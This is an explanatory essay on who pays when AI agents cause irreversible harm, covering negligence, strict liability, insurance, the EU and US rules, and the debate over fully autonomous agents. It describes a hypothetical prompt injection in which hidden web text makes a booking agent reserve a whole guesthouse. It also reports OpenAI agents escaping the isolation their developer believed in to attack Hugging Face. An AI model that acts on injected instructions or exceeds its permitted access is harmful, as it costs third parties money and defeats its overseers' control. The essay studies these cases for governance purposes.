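When an agent's action cannot be reversed, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose a software company builds a booking agent and a travel app deploys it. Hidden text on a web page leads the agent to reserve all twelve rooms of a guesthouse for two nights, at 110 euros per room per night. The app notices on the day of arrival and cancels, which the booking terms allow, but the owner has already turned other guests away and loses 2,640 euros. She has no contract with the software company and cannot see what happened inside the agent. Whether she is compensated depends on liability law, the rules on who must pay for harm to others.

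### Fault, strict liability and many hands

Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, the victim must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the loss. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only that the agent caused the loss, and the company pays no matter how careful it was. Under product liability, a careful manufacturer still pays for a defective product, but the victim must prove the defect, which is difficult with an agent that behaves differently from one session to the next.

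The software company can argue that it told its customers to limit the number of rooms per booking, and the travel app can argue that it relied on the software company's tests. The person who planted the hidden text is the most to blame, but the owner will probably never find them. Legal scholars call this the "many hands" problem. Under a fault rule, the owner could sue both companies and lose both cases. Some legislators therefore add joint and several liability, which lets her collect the whole sum from either company and leaves the two to divide the cost.

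The liability rule also affects which precautions companies take. Suppose the app handles 100,000 trips a year, and one in 10,000 ends in a false booking of this size. Guesthouses then lose a total of 26,400 euros a year. A cap on rooms that costs the company 10,000 euros a year and prevents half of these bookings would save the guesthouses 13,200. A strictly liable company will install the cap because it costs less than the damages it prevents. A company liable only for carelessness will install it if it expects a court to find the omission unreasonable, and courts have rarely had to decide which precautions are reasonable for agents. But a strictly liable company also pays for accidents that no sensible precaution would prevent, so it may raise its prices or stop dealing with small guesthouses.

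The owner faces another obstacle that is not specific to AI. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, without injury or property damage. Much of the harm that shopping and office agents can do is purely financial.

### What researchers proposed

In *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and co-author of "IDs for AI Systems", starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. He does not argue that courts should apply agency law directly to software, and he warns against copying the rule that ties a person's liability for an agent's wrongs to their control over the agent, because a company could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

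Kolt suggests asking instead which company was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to repair it. That means companies with access to safety tests, the power to change the agent's design, and money. Both companies in the guesthouse case qualify, since the software company can change the model, the travel app can cap the number of rooms, and either can presumably pay 2,640 euros. The criterion rules out blaming the agent, but a judge would still have to divide the cost between the two companies.

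Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when to hold a company liable. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, makes people liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising those who act for them. A similar rule for AI would cover the choices that developers and deployers make long before any harm occurs. The *Restatement* limits this liability to foreseeable harm, which could excuse too much when agents are unpredictable by nature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that unpredictability is no excuse, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable and published incidents already put deployers on notice that agents exceed their instructions. Each published incident therefore strengthens future claims, which gives companies another reason to keep incidents quiet.

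Other scholars want to drop the need to prove fault. According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Anat Lior argues for strict liability based on the rule that makes employers answer for their employees. She accepts that an agent may have several principals, including its developer and its deployer, and would hold hackers liable after a security breach. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation with which Kolt is affiliated, would reserve strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The guesthouse owner would get nothing under this version, but it is easier to defend because the law already applies strict liability to some very dangerous activities.

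The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable. The bill would void contracts that pass the cost to others, bar forced arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. A second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat these AI models as products and allow joint and several liability along the chain from developer to deployer.

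Some researchers want compulsory insurance because even a strict rule achieves little if the liable company cannot pay. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators require minimum cover and that insurers charge more for agents with more agency, especially in sensitive areas, unless the developer adds safety mechanisms. The proposal follows the example of car insurance, where insurers pushed for airbags. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers already sell some policies for AI, but warns that insurance could make companies careless unless their liability also depends on whether they checked the agent's constraints.

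Insurers would also face correlated losses. Car accidents are mostly unrelated, but one flaw in a popular model could harm the customers of a thousand deployers in the same week. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel where speakers discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a very large accident through a common pool, and the law caps their total liability. The cap makes the risk insurable, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it.

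### What governments adopted

The European Commission came closest to a liability law specific to AI. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would still have required claimants to prove fault but made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a careless act had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

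Part of the idea survives in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which makes strict liability for defects a legal requirement and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order disclosure and may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the guesthouse owner could not use it to recover lost business.

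California passed a narrower law, AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability, an unofficial website, lists defences that remain: the AI did not cause the injury, nobody could have foreseen it, the victim shares the blame, or the company took ordinary care. So the travel app cannot blame the agent, but it can still blame the software company. Kolt discusses the defence that AB 316 removes, but he traces the concern to articles from the 1990s, so the match is weak evidence that recent papers on agents influenced the law.

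Singapore has no special liability rule for agents. IMDA's framework advises organisations to agree with developers and tool suppliers on who is responsible for what, in contracts where necessary, while the deployer stays accountable for its agents. This arrangement works between companies of similar size. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how one large AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A small travel app has little power to refuse such terms. A contract between two companies also usually doesn't help outsiders who never signed it, like the guesthouse owner.

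Consumer and data-protection authorities can also apply their existing rules. Keith reports that Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Washington panel that the agency's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could cover companies that use AI. Rieke said lawyers would pursue the company, not the model. The UK's data protection regulator similarly said in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the compliance of the agents they develop or deploy.

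A Canadian tribunal had reached much the same conclusion in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case involved a small sum, a chatbot and a paying customer, so it offers little guidance on what a deployer owes to people who aren't its customers.

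### The case against full autonomy

Liability rules leave companies free to deploy any agent whose mistakes they can pay for. Four researchers at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents would attack in 2026, wanted to rule out some agents altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a fully autonomous agent is one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A booking agent that pays without asking would not meet this definition if it could use only the tools its developer supplied. The argument has four premises:

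1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each step up hands the system some control that a person had before. At the bottom of their scale the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At the top, the model writes new code and executes it.
2. Risks to people grow as people give up control. Mitchell and colleagues examined fourteen values. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they found that more autonomy brings more risk. For some others, such as efficiency and relevance, the benefits can grow as well.
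3. Full autonomy removes a safeguard. At the lower levels developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, while semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

They conclude that people should always keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

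Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help explain human intelligence, make up for human error, or lead to an artificial general intelligence that solves problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control. This answers the third argument better than the second, since human control will not reassure someone who distrusts human judgement.

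For a legislator, the weakest part of the paper is its definition of full autonomy, which doesn't match its scale. Coding agents such as Claude Code write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But if they work inside a sandbox, they do not go "beyond predefined constraints", so they fall outside the definition. A ban based on the scale would outlaw a popular kind of software, while one based on the definition would require security engineers to judge how good the constraints are.

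The fourth premise has also become harder to defend, because programmers find such agents useful, though that usefulness may not depend on removing the constraints. Keeping a person in control does not always reduce risk, either. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic reviewer did. Mitchell and colleagues could accept such a reviewer, since they argue that people must set the limits and be able to step in, but not that people must approve every action.

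The July 2026 attack supports the third premise, because OpenAI's agents found ways out that the company had not foreseen. It also shows a problem with using the conclusion as a rule. OpenAI believed that it had isolated the agents, so it would have had no reason to think that a law against building unconstrained agents applied to it.

### Limits on autonomy in law

Governments restrict autonomy for particular decisions. The EU's general data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the person consents or another law allows them. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A US defence directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but does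 not ban autonomous weapons.

The EU's AI Act, Singapore's framework, and the American and Five Eyes guidance on agents contain no general ban on full autonomy. Singapore's IMDA even describes an arrangement in which the agent operates and a person only observes. The nearest equivalent to a ban is the cyber agencies' non-binding advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues cite "Chilling autonomy", a 2024 workshop paper by P. Cihon on enforcing human oversight of agents. The author is evidently Peter Cihon, the contact for CAISI's request on agent security. CAISI therefore probably knew this research when it asked about oversight, but it did not propose a limit on autonomy.

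Governments and companies adopted procedural commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

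Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Auditors could still find weak controls like those that failed in July if they have enough access, but their reports will help only if someone acts on them. Illinois went further and passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Neither the accord nor the audit requirement limits how autonomous an agent may be.

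Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the same hearing that agents now act so quickly and frequently that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A law requiring close human control would therefore disrupt how leading companies already work, and the disruption would grow as they came to depend more on AI monitoring.

### Why neither proposal became general law

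Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Negligence, product liability and consumer law cover many cases, especially those where a deployer harms its own customers. The gaps appear when an agent does something nobody intended. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), expects cases in which an agent's conduct would be criminal if a person did it, but nobody is responsible under current law. Courts have also set few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. The case for relying on existing law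 is therefore plausible for the travel app's customers but weak for strangers like the guesthouse owner.

Lawmakers also had little harm from agents to point to until 2026, and the timing of their decisions fits this. The Commission gave up its directive more than a year before the first serious break-ins, and American senators wrote a bill on hacking by agents within three months of the Hugging Face attack. Harm from chatbots came earlier and had a similar effect. When Senator Josh Hawley introduced a product liability bill in autumn 2025, he spoke of parents suing over harm to their children, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Losses from agents are still small by the standards of the companies involved. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread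 deaths. But rules adopted only after a catastrophe come too late to give developers a reason to prevent it.

Industry opposition explains much of what happened to liability proposals. Technology trade groups lobbied against the European directive. American companies have been more open to other kinds of regulation, and several executives called for government rules in 2026. According to a Baker Botts summary, the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would require testing, public reports, outside evaluators and incident reporting. The summary mentions no new right for victims to sue. This fits companies' interests, because they can budget for an audit, while a strict liability claim has no obvious upper limit. Businesses that deploy agents would gain if developers could not pass the whole risk to them by contract, but they have been less visible in the debate.

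American opponents of these proposals most often argue that they would weaken the United States in competition with other countries. The magazine *Reason* argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules, saying they could slow US development. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that many Republicans stress competition with China. This argument works better against a ban on development than against liability. An American ban would bind only developers within its reach, whereas liability depends on where the harm occurs, so a Chinese company selling an agent in Ohio would face the same rule as an American one. Victims would still find it much harder to collect from a foreign developer with no American assets, particularly one that only publishes a model for others to download.

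The lack of an agency with a mandate explains why the proposed ban on full autonomy did not become policy. It hardly explains the outcome for liability rules, because courts already hear claims for damages and state attorneys general already sue companies. Nobody licenses general software before its release. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices can restrict autonomy in their own fields, but an agent that books rooms one day and edits a database the next falls under none of them.

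### Bills pending in December 2026

The 2026 incidents have reopened the question of liability, at least in the United States. The table lists the main texts and whether each would have helped if the guesthouse had been in New Jersey.

| Text | Who would pay, and when | Would it cover the twelve false bookings? | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Developers, for defective AI products; deployers mainly for misuse or unauthorised changes | Perhaps, if the agent was defective | Introduced in autumn 2025 |
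| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a product | Perhaps; it covers financial harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers without reasonable safeguards against hacking; operators whose agents recklessly cause hacking damage | Probably not, as the agent only made bookings | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
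| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Perhaps; it would help third parties sue | Draft released in October 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers, even if they took reasonable care | No; it protects users | In committee in November 2026 |

When several parties may be responsible for a harm, the AI LEAD Act places liability on the developer first. A deployer can ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would instead make each of them liable for the full damages if both contributed to the harm, and would bar courts from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI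 Liability* (2026).

The Hawley–Murphy bill is the most direct response to the Hugging Face attack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal hacking law to developers that knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do and failed to add reasonable safeguards. It would also add criminal penalties, and Senator Chris Murphy spoke of prison for executives. Liability would still depend on fault, so "reasonable" safeguards would need a definition, which NIST's voluntary practices for agents that break out could supply.

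Representative Lori Trahan's draft comes closest to what advocates of strict liability want. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Supporters of the New Jersey bill say it follows a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other advocacy groups, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. A model bill can become law more directly than a proposal in a journal article because legislators can copy its text.

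Agency law has reached Congress in a different form. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to a summary of the earlier draft by Warner's office (2026), agents would owe their users a "duty of loyalty". Kolt had examined loyalty as one of four problems in governing agents, but legal scholars had proposed similar duties for online platforms years before, so his influence is possible at most. The duty would protect the traveller from an agent that takes commissions from hotels, but it would not protect the guesthouse.

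The incidents have done much less to advance a ban on full autonomy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed barring systems that surpass human cognition and performance, which would limit ability. In response, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues that Congress should regulate an agent's powers, such as access to a protected database or permission to spend money, because regulators can observe these more easily than intelligence. It calls for isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, logs and shutdown mechanisms. This would in effect make existing security advice compulsory, without requiring a definition of full autonomy.

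None of the federal texts is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The New Jersey bill can carry over because the state's session runs for two years. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A liability law would therefore need either Trump's signature or enough Republicans who agree with Hawley to override a veto.
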